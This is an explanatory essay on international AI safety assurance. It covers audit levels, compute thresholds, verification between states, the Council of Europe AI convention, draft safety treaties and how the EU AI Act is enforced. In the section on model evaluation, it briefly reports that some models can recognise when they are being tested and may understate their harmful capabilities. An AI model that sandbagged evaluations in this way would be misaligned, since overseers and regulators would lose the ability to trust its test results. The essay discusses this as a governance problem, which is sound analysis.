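# International regimes for AI safety assurance: binding regulation, peer review, safety standards and voluntary commitments

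## What safety assurance is and why it crosses borders

Safety assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. Airline passengers have it when they board an aircraft they could not inspect themselves. The term comes from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). In artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns whether outsiders, many of them in other countries, have good grounds for believing that the companies building the most powerful systems are doing so safely. An international regime for AI safety assurance is a set of shared rules that covers more than one state, along with any procedures for checking and enforcing them. It can rest on binding regulation, peer review, non-binding safety standards or voluntary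 commitments, and usually on a mixture of these.

The British guidance uses "assurance" to mean the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The definition above applies the word to the result, since a company can run many tests and leave nobody justifiably confident. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, by Thinks Strategy and Insight, found that organisations within Britain also mean different things by the term. Usage differs further between countries. In Chinese, the word *anquan* covers both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection against attackers), and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) notes that China's national AI terminology standard offers no widely accepted translation of "AI assurance". Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. To avoid this, the paper proposes asking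 which claim someone is making, within what system boundary, against which class of risk and on what evidence. "Our model is safe" answers none of these questions. A critic could more easily challenge a specific claim, such as "Our model, as customers reach it through our website, gives an untrained person no substantial help in making a pathogen, and here are the tests".

### Safety and the evidence for it

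A system can be safe without any assurance that it is. If a developer trains a harmless model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) but keeps no records that others can check, outsiders cannot tell it from a dangerous model that also lacks such records.

A compliant system may also be unsafe, which is the more awkward case for regulators. Inspectors might prove that a model used less computing power than a legal limit, or scored below a set mark on a test of dangerous abilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that someone would still have to show that the limit or mark addresses the danger that prompted it.

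Accurate findings can also mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating one part of a company as if it stood for the whole. An auditor may find the flagship product well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally, with wider permissions. Or the auditor may test one configuration, and a week later the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. In both cases the audit is accurate about what it covered, but readers who take it as a verdict on the whole company draw the wrong conclusion.

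Older industries use safety cases, which are meant to expose such gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain formally introduced them for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. They are useful because a sceptic can challenge a particular step of the argument.

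Assurance also comes in degrees. Auditors in other fields distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four levels for AI. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system, mostly from the outside, and accepts much of what the company says without checking it. The second level takes at least months and adds internal documents and staff interviews. At the third, auditors work over several years with full access to the models. At the fourth, they verify continuously and can rule out deliberate deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the first level to be the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

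### What there is to check

Most proposals concentrate on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, whether they train a model from scratch or significantly extend an existing one. As rivals improve, a model falls more than a year behind and is no longer covered, even though it can do as much harm as before.

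Some laws draw the line by training compute instead, meaning the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. For the usual kind of language model a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

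Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of the text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators find this figure convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and the European Union's AI Act uses it. But it measures what went into a model, whereas Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, which they argue bears more directly on risk.

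A model evaluation is a test that measures some property of a model, such as what it can do. For example, an evaluator might give the model access to a practice computer network and count how many machines it breaks into. How useful the result is depends partly on the evaluator's own access to the model. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only send requests and read replies, much as a customer does, while "white-box" access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. Some models can now also distinguish a test from ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that such a model may understate its harmful capabilities, so a reassuring score is weaker evidence than it appears.

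An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. It is usually not fully "open source", because the developer withholds the training data and training software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that release is irreversible, since a company can open a closed model later but can never recall an open one. The company also can't see what users do with the model, and users can retrain it to remove the safeguards. But open weights also help assurance, because independent researchers can examine the model and check the developer's claims without asking permission.

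### Two links

Any international regime has to provide assurance at two levels. A developer assures its own regulator, or the public, that its systems meet the requirement, and a state assures other states that the developers on its territory do so. Either kind of assurance can fail even if the other succeeds. A company might show its home regulator everything in confidence, so foreign governments would have only the regulator's account to rely on. Or a state might share all its records with other states, but those records might contain only what companies chose to report.

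Baker and colleagues argue that a government may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting it alone could leave the government at a strategic disadvantage. It therefore needs verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules.

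Checking another state's compliance is harder than checking a company at home. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that the large computing jobs a state has declared are what it claims and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared ones in known or hidden data centres. A domestic regulator can use legal powers to search and to compel answers. A foreign government has no such powers unless an agreement grants them, and it must consider that the other state may be helping to conceal a breach. The RAND paper finds that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined cheat could probably get round monitoring built into or attached to AI chips until the technology improves. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about the near term, because physical inspection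 of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. States would have to let the inspectors in, which is a political difficulty rather than an engineering one.

### Why one state's rules do not suffice

A company can run a model in a data centre in one country and sell access to it in most others. The customers' governments can set conditions on the sale, but they did not observe the training and have no staff at the data centre. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that a handful of countries develop the advanced systems, but access to many of them is hard to confine within borders.

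Copying weakens control further. Once a model's weights are public, a ban in one country does not remove the copies in others. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. However, Tse and colleagues say that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Closed models can also leak. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without the safeguards on the public product.

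AI agents carry out tasks by operating other software, so they directly affect the systems they connect to. An agent running on a server in one country can do damage on a server in another, and the second country may have little legal power over the company that built the agent.

The leading AI developers are mainly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI). Most governments have no frontier developer at home to regulate, so they depend almost entirely on assurance from another state. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

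One argument against a shared regime is that a state with a large market can write strict rules that foreign companies will follow to gain access. The Institute for Law and AI's *International AI Institutions* lists this approach among the alternatives to new international bodies. It gives the state some influence over companies that want customers in that market, but much less over developers that can do without them or over copies of a model already in circulation. Companies also have a commercial reason to want a common approach. The UK government observes that British firms must demonstrate compliance in ways that trading partners abroad understand.

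### The instruments

Seven terms cover the tools from which states and companies build such regimes. None of them is peculiar to AI.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Creates a legal duty; a breach is unlawful whether or not a penalty follows | A law that requires drivers to wear seat belts |
| Supranational regulation | Law from a body above the state that applies directly to companies | The European Union regulation that makes airlines compensate passengers for cancelled flights |
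| Treaty | A binding agreement between states, which reaches companies only through each state's own law | The conventions under which countries accept each other's driving licences |
| Peer review | Examination by others of the same kind, who report findings but cannot impose penalties | Teachers from one school who observe lessons at another and write up what they saw |
| Third-party audit | Examination by an independent body that is neither the company in question, nor its regulator, nor a competitor | An accountancy firm's yearly check of a company's books |
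| Safety standard | A published specification of good practice, which binds only if a law or contract makes it do so | A specification for how much impact a bicycle helmet must absorb |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company or government that creates no legal duty | A supermarket's pledge to use less plastic packaging |

These approaches partly complement each other. An auditor needs something to check a company against, which can be a law, a standard or the company's own promises. The British guidance goes further, saying that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The Institute for Law and AI observes that informal norms can still carry force, although they are less precise and less enforceable than law.

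An independent auditor may still be unable to see the evidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms name lack of access to information about AI systems as a barrier. Companies may withhold this information for commercial reasons or because they worry about the security of their systems.

### Five questions for any regime

Five questions bring out the differences between one regime and another:

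1. What does the developer or the state promise?
2. Who checks, and with what access?
3. What follows from failure?
4. Whom does the regime cover?
5. Can outsiders see the result?

Restaurant inspection in England, Wales and Northern Ireland is an example of safety assurance. The law requires restaurants to handle food hygienically, keep their premises in a fit condition and manage food safety properly, but not to guarantee that nobody ever falls ill. Local council officers check compliance, generally without notice, and can enter the kitchen, open the refrigerators and read the temperature records. A restaurant that does badly gets a low score and instructions to fix the problems. Officers can close a kitchen that poses an imminent risk to health, and serious breaches can lead to court. The scheme covers restaurants, takeaways and other food businesses in those three places, but does not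 apply in other countries such as France.

The council publishes a restaurant's hygiene score, from 0 to 5, online. In Wales and Northern Ireland the restaurant must also display it at the entrance, but in England this is voluntary. Even if an English and a Welsh kitchen are equally clean and equally well inspected, a passer-by in Wales has more assurance.

Other changes do more damage. If the officers had to give a week's notice, the score would measure how well the staff can clean in a week. If the cook from the restaurant next door inspected the kitchen, he would know where to look, but he might go easy on a friend or hard on a competitor, and he could not close the kitchen. If the owner just put a promise of cleanliness in the window, customers would learn only that he was willing to make that promise.

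The scheme works only at the first link. If the French government wanted to know whether British kitchens were clean, it would have to trust the councils' scores, ask to see how the councils reached them, or get permission to send its own inspectors.

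## What a legal obligation adds

Researchers could measure the effect of the Welsh duty to display hygiene scores by comparing how many restaurants display them in Wales and in England, where display is voluntary. International agreements rarely allow such a clean comparison, because binding treaties and declarations usually contain different promises and often involve different states. Legal scholars and political scientists have therefore argued for more than thirty years about how much making an agreement binding achieves, mostly in relation to trade, arms control and the environment.

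### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), describe how "legalised" an agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

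The sentence "Developers should test their models responsibly" is low on obligation, precision and delegation. Replacing "should" with "must" in a statute adds obligation, but a developer could still claim that almost any test was responsible. Specifying which models to test, for which dangerous ability and by what method adds precision. The developer and the government might still disagree about whether a test followed that method. If an outside body can settle the disagreement, the rule also has delegation.

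Abbott and Snidal reserve the term "hard law" for rules that are high on obligation, precision and delegation, although a vague rule can qualify if a court or agency has the power to make it precise later. Rules that are weaker on any of these dimensions are soft law. "Binding" refers only to obligation, so a binding treaty can still be soft law. Hard law makes a promise more credible and reduces later argument, because the parties have already settled what the words mean or who decides. But it takes longer to negotiate, and the parties give up some sovereignty, especially where they delegate authority.

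In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala argues that an agreement is either binding, which he calls a contract, or non-binding, which he calls a pledge. He dislikes the term "soft" because other writers often use it for agreements that demand little or have weak arrangements for review and penalties. Governments trade legal form, content and review against each other, so those that insist on a contract may get it only by accepting weaker content or review. On this view, a citizen who hears that an AI agreement is "legally binding" knows very little about it.

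### Whether high compliance is good news

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observe in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaties most of the time, because governments negotiate agreements they can live with and reopening every decision would take too much time and effort. They find that states usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or large social and economic changes take time, and only rarely because they cheat deliberately. They therefore favour managing compliance through reports, technical help and dispute settlement over punishing breaches. Sanctions also burden the states that impose them, and states seldom use them.

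Governments may well lack the capacity to meet their AI commitments. A government could promise in good faith to evaluate every frontier model on its territory and then fail to hire the evaluators. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reports that regulators largely lack the computing resources to evaluate such models independently, and rely on what developers tell them or voluntarily let them see. Money, training or a shared team of testers might solve this problem, but a penalty would not.

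George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that there is a selection problem, because states prefer to sign treaties they would have little trouble keeping. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If fifty governments promise to publish a national AI strategy that each has already drafted, all of them will comply, but the treaty will have changed nothing. States gain more from cheating on a deeper treaty, so the parties need a stronger threat of punishment to hold the agreement together.

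Both accounts predict few breaches, so counting them cannot settle this dispute. Settling it would require knowing what each state would have done without the obligation, which nobody observes. For AI, which account is right probably depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents demands little of a state, so a breach is likely to result from confusion or understaffing, which the management approach can address. A limit on training is different, because clear wording and a well-staffed regulator do not remove the fear of falling behind that Baker and colleagues describe.

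*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) sets out four legitimate reasons that states also have to avoid binding agreements. First, sometimes the parties only need to coordinate. If every government would gain from a common format for incident reports, none has a reason to depart from it and a legal duty adds nothing. Second, punishment between states usually destroys value. A domestic fine transfers money, but a trade sanction hurts both sides, so it is worthwhile only if the breaches it deters would have done more harm than the sanction does. Third, states that expect circumstances to change may want rules they can easily revise or abandon. Fourth, non-binding pronouncements by courts and other international bodies can shape what states expect of one another, beyond anything those states agreed to.

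### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention about the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention is high on obligation and low on the other two dimensions.

Nearly every article of the treaty uses "shall" to state the parties' duties. The only reservation allowed lets a federal state adapt its duties to its own division of powers. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

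The duties are general. Article 16, the closest to safety assurance, obliges each party to have measures that identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The convention sets no compute threshold, list of dangerous capabilities or maximum level of risk. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that a party may rely on measures it already has, and that these may include guidance and other non-binding measures. A state could therefore meet parts of a binding obligation by issuing guidance. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the governments that negotiated the convention would find it hard to reject.

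The convention is even looser about whom it covers. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other private actors, which include frontier developers in most of their business, a party must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. Three parties or signatories have made different declarations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures without naming any.

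Three exemptions matter for powerful systems:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- So is research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

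The third exemption covers much of what a foreign government would want to know about a frontier model, since training and early tests take place before release. However, the parties undertake to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including those for most private sector activity, to limit the treaty's effect. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, calls the private sector provision a "get-out clause". Both go slightly too far, because a party that did nothing about private developers would be in breach. However, a breach would be hard to prove if the party had taken even weak measures.

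No one could rule on the question either. Each party reports on its own activities within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to a conference of the parties. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. States that disagree about what the treaty means must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful methods. The strongest check is the independent oversight body that each party must have at home, with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. That may give a country's own citizens some assurance, but a foreign government would be relying on the country's report about itself.

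The convention's design, with its reports, consultations and friendly settlements, resembles the approach Chayes and Chayes describe, but the one ratification so far fits the account by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom better. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and met its obligations for private actors by citing a law it had passed two years earlier. It will therefore have little trouble complying, and the convention will hardly change what companies in Europe have to do.

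The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of more than three months. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so in December 2026 it binds nobody as a party. China did not take part in the drafting. It can join only after the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

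Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the result "expressive hard law", according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. Governments gain a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty while its mechanisms go unused. Their signatures have some legal effect, because the general law of treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Part of the delay is due to ordinary parliamentary and ministerial procedure. But the article also suggests that governments are wary of the conference of the parties, whose interpretations could in time become shared expectations and limit their choices at home. This is the fourth of Guzman and Meyer's reasons for caution, and it seems to apply here even though the conference cannot punish anyone.

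### Strict treaties without parties

Researchers have also drafted agreements that would be hard law by any definition. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and add their own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Auditors would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, along with its developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because development could otherwise continue.

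A threshold in FLOP is precise, but proposals differ widely on where to set it. Those that Scholefield and colleagues review place their lowest threshold at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest and the most lenient differ by a factor of 10,000. Any threshold also has to change over time, because developers need less computing power to reach the same capability as algorithms improve. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for a review as often as every couple of months. A treaty that needs ratification for each change could not keep up. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention, for instance, takes effect only after all parties have accepted it. A precise compute rule therefore requires delegating to a standing body the power to change the number without going back to every parliament.

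The decision to pause is much less precise than the trigger. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluation is immature, and they cite the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. The outcome then depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes have to show that a model is dangerous, development can continue after an inconclusive test. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals are among those in the review, would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, so an inconclusive test would stop development. Two treaties with identical thresholds and auditors could therefore produce opposite outcomes for most frontier models.

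The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation whose researchers expect artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accordingly propose to stop development towards it, possibly for decades. Their draft sets two thresholds:

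| Training compute | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

Scher and colleagues estimate that two 2025 models, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. New training on that scale would be illegal, but people could keep using existing models.

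The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit others. To verify the limits, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcement would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans and extend to disrupting a forbidden project. The draft has to cover every country because, on its authors' estimate, a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

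The draft agreement is as deep as an agreement can be, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense of the term. It forbids what the leading companies now spend most of their money on, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous, and it includes the inspection and punishment that Downs and his colleagues consider necessary. The same features deter states from joining. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead and that verification might leak sensitive information.

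Chatham House considers enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to accept international limits on them, and its current government would rather shield them from any regulation. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The institute thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis.

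Better drafting cannot do much about the American part of this objection, which concerns interests. The Chinese part is partly about the method of inspection. Inspectors who count chips and check what kind of work the chips are doing need to see less than auditors who examine the model itself, so the MIRI draft, despite its severity, may be easier to accept on this point than the conditional treaty. The advantage is small, since monitoring chip use still exposes something about training. The current dialogue between the two governments does not solve the problem either, because it involves no binding limits or inspections.

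A strict treaty could still come into force among states that would lose little by joining. The Loop compares this to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 but which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Ten developers

An example with invented numbers shows how depth, participation and compliance pull against one another. Suppose that ten developers each carry one unit of risk. Then:

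risk removed = developers covered × share of risk removed where they obey × rate of compliance

A binding regime covers four developers, each posing one unit of risk. Its strict rules remove 80% of the risk when developers obey them, which they do 90% of the time, so the regime removes 4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.88 units. A voluntary regime attracts nine such developers with milder promises. These remove 40% of the risk when developers keep them, which they do half the time, so the regime removes 9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.8 units.

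The binding regime removes more units here, but that could easily change. If it lost two of its four developers, it would remove only 1.44 units, less than the voluntary regime. The voluntary regime would match the binding regime's original 2.88 units if its members kept their promises 80% of the time (9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.88).

These two regimes differ in strictness, participation and compliance. We can isolate the effect of the legal duty by giving the voluntary regime the same strict rules and the same four developers while leaving its compliance at 50%. It then removes 1.6 units, so the legal duty accounts for the remaining 1.28. If all nine developers accepted the strict rules voluntarily, they would need to comply only 40% of the time to match the binding regime. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would doubt that they could manage even that, since promises that require twice as much are harder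 to keep.

The example so far assumes that the compliance rates are known. If nobody checks compliance with the voluntary regime, outsiders might know only that it is between 20% and 80%, and so that the regime removes between 0.72 and 2.88 units. The voluntary regime might be doing as well as the binding one, but outsiders would have no grounds for relying on it. A binding rule that nobody checks has the same problem. The inspections and published findings that often accompany a legal duty may matter more for assurance, as distinct from safety, than the duty itself.

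Adding up units makes sense when each developer causes separate harm, such as fraud committed with its model. It makes less sense if a single developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose instead that each of the ten developers, left alone, has an independent 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The binding regime lowers a covered developer's chance to 2.8%, and the voluntary regime lowers it to 8%.

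| Regime (invented figures) | Units of risk removed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% |
| Voluntary, nine developers, 50% compliance | 1.80 | 58% |
| Binding, four developers | 2.88 | 53% |
| Voluntary, nine developers, 80% compliance | 2.88 | 52% |
| Binding on four, voluntary on five others | 3.88 | 47% |
| Binding on all ten | 7.20 | 25% |

The binding regime still beats the voluntary one as first described, and using both together beats either. But coverage now counts for more. When harms add up, the tenth developer to come under the binding rules is worth 0.72 units, exactly as much as the first. When one failure is enough, bringing in the first developer lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points and bringing in the tenth lowers it by almost 6, because safety at one company is worth little while the others may cause the same disaster. Even if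 the four covered developers became perfectly safe, the six outside would leave a 47% chance. (If each developer's chance were tiny, say one in a million, this effect would nearly vanish and the simple sum would be a good guide.)

Assuming that every developer poses the same risk also makes any regime that leaves someone out look more effective than it would be. A developer that takes more risks than its rivals has more to lose by accepting rules, so it has more reason to stay outside the regime or move to a state that has not joined. If one such developer were certain to cause the catastrophe, the figure in the last column would be 100% for every regime that did not include it, however strict the rules and however well the others complied.

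## Binding regulation by the European Union

The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. As supranational regulation, the Act applies directly to companies, and within the EU it largely removes the need for one state to assure another. A single regulator, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models across all 27 member states through its AI Office. Portugal does not have to trust the French government's account of a French developer, because both countries rely on the Commission.

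Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission (2026) explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that these rules address large-scale harm, for example from biological or nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, manipulation or loss of control.

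### How a model comes under the rules

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but doubling the number of parameters would put it above.

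The company that trains the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if it fails to substantiate this, the model stays under the strict rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

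The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Its amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). A treaty with a compute limit would need this kind of delegation.

Under Article 55, the company then has four duties in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models:

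- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
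- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it with adequate cybersecurity.

In Abbott and Snidal's terms, these duties are high on obligation and fairly low on precision. Article 55 does not specify how dangerous a model may be, and two competent engineers could disagree about what "adequate" cybersecurity means. The EU left most of this detail to a separate document.

### The Code of Practice

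Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting companies and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, which should give them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

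The safety and security chapter specifies documents and procedures for meeting the duties of Article 55. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will identify and measure systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. For each model, it writes a model report that applies the framework and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

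For example, a company might state in its framework that it will not release a model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen. The model report would describe the tests, the results and the filters the company added in response. External evaluators might then try to get past the filters. This resembles a safety case, but the company itself chooses, and has to justify, the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

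A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could submit its own procedures and explain how they satisfy each part of Article 55. This applies to Meta, which has not signed, and to xAI on transparency and copyright, because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing does not prove compliance, because only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption that a company complies. The AI Office can check whether signatories follow the Code.

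The Code is therefore a voluntary commitment with legal consequences. Breaking it is not in itself a breach of the Act, but a signatory that ignores the Code would have to find other evidence that it complies with the Act. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies that put models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

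The Commission can begin enforcement by demanding the documents that a company has to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what evaluators may access. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity so that the company cannot learn which tests they run. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts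 they have had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. On paper, this access is close to the full access that Brundage and colleagues describe at their third level of assurance, but evaluators would have it for a single investigation rather than for several years.

The Commission can request that a company comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that fails to comply. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. The company may also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

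The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company might contest this power in court, because the articles of the Act that list the Commission's powers over model providers do not mention interim measures.

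The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, show it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to act, but steps in an investigation restart this period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

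### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this seems too late because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests.

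Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, so the total is uncertain. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

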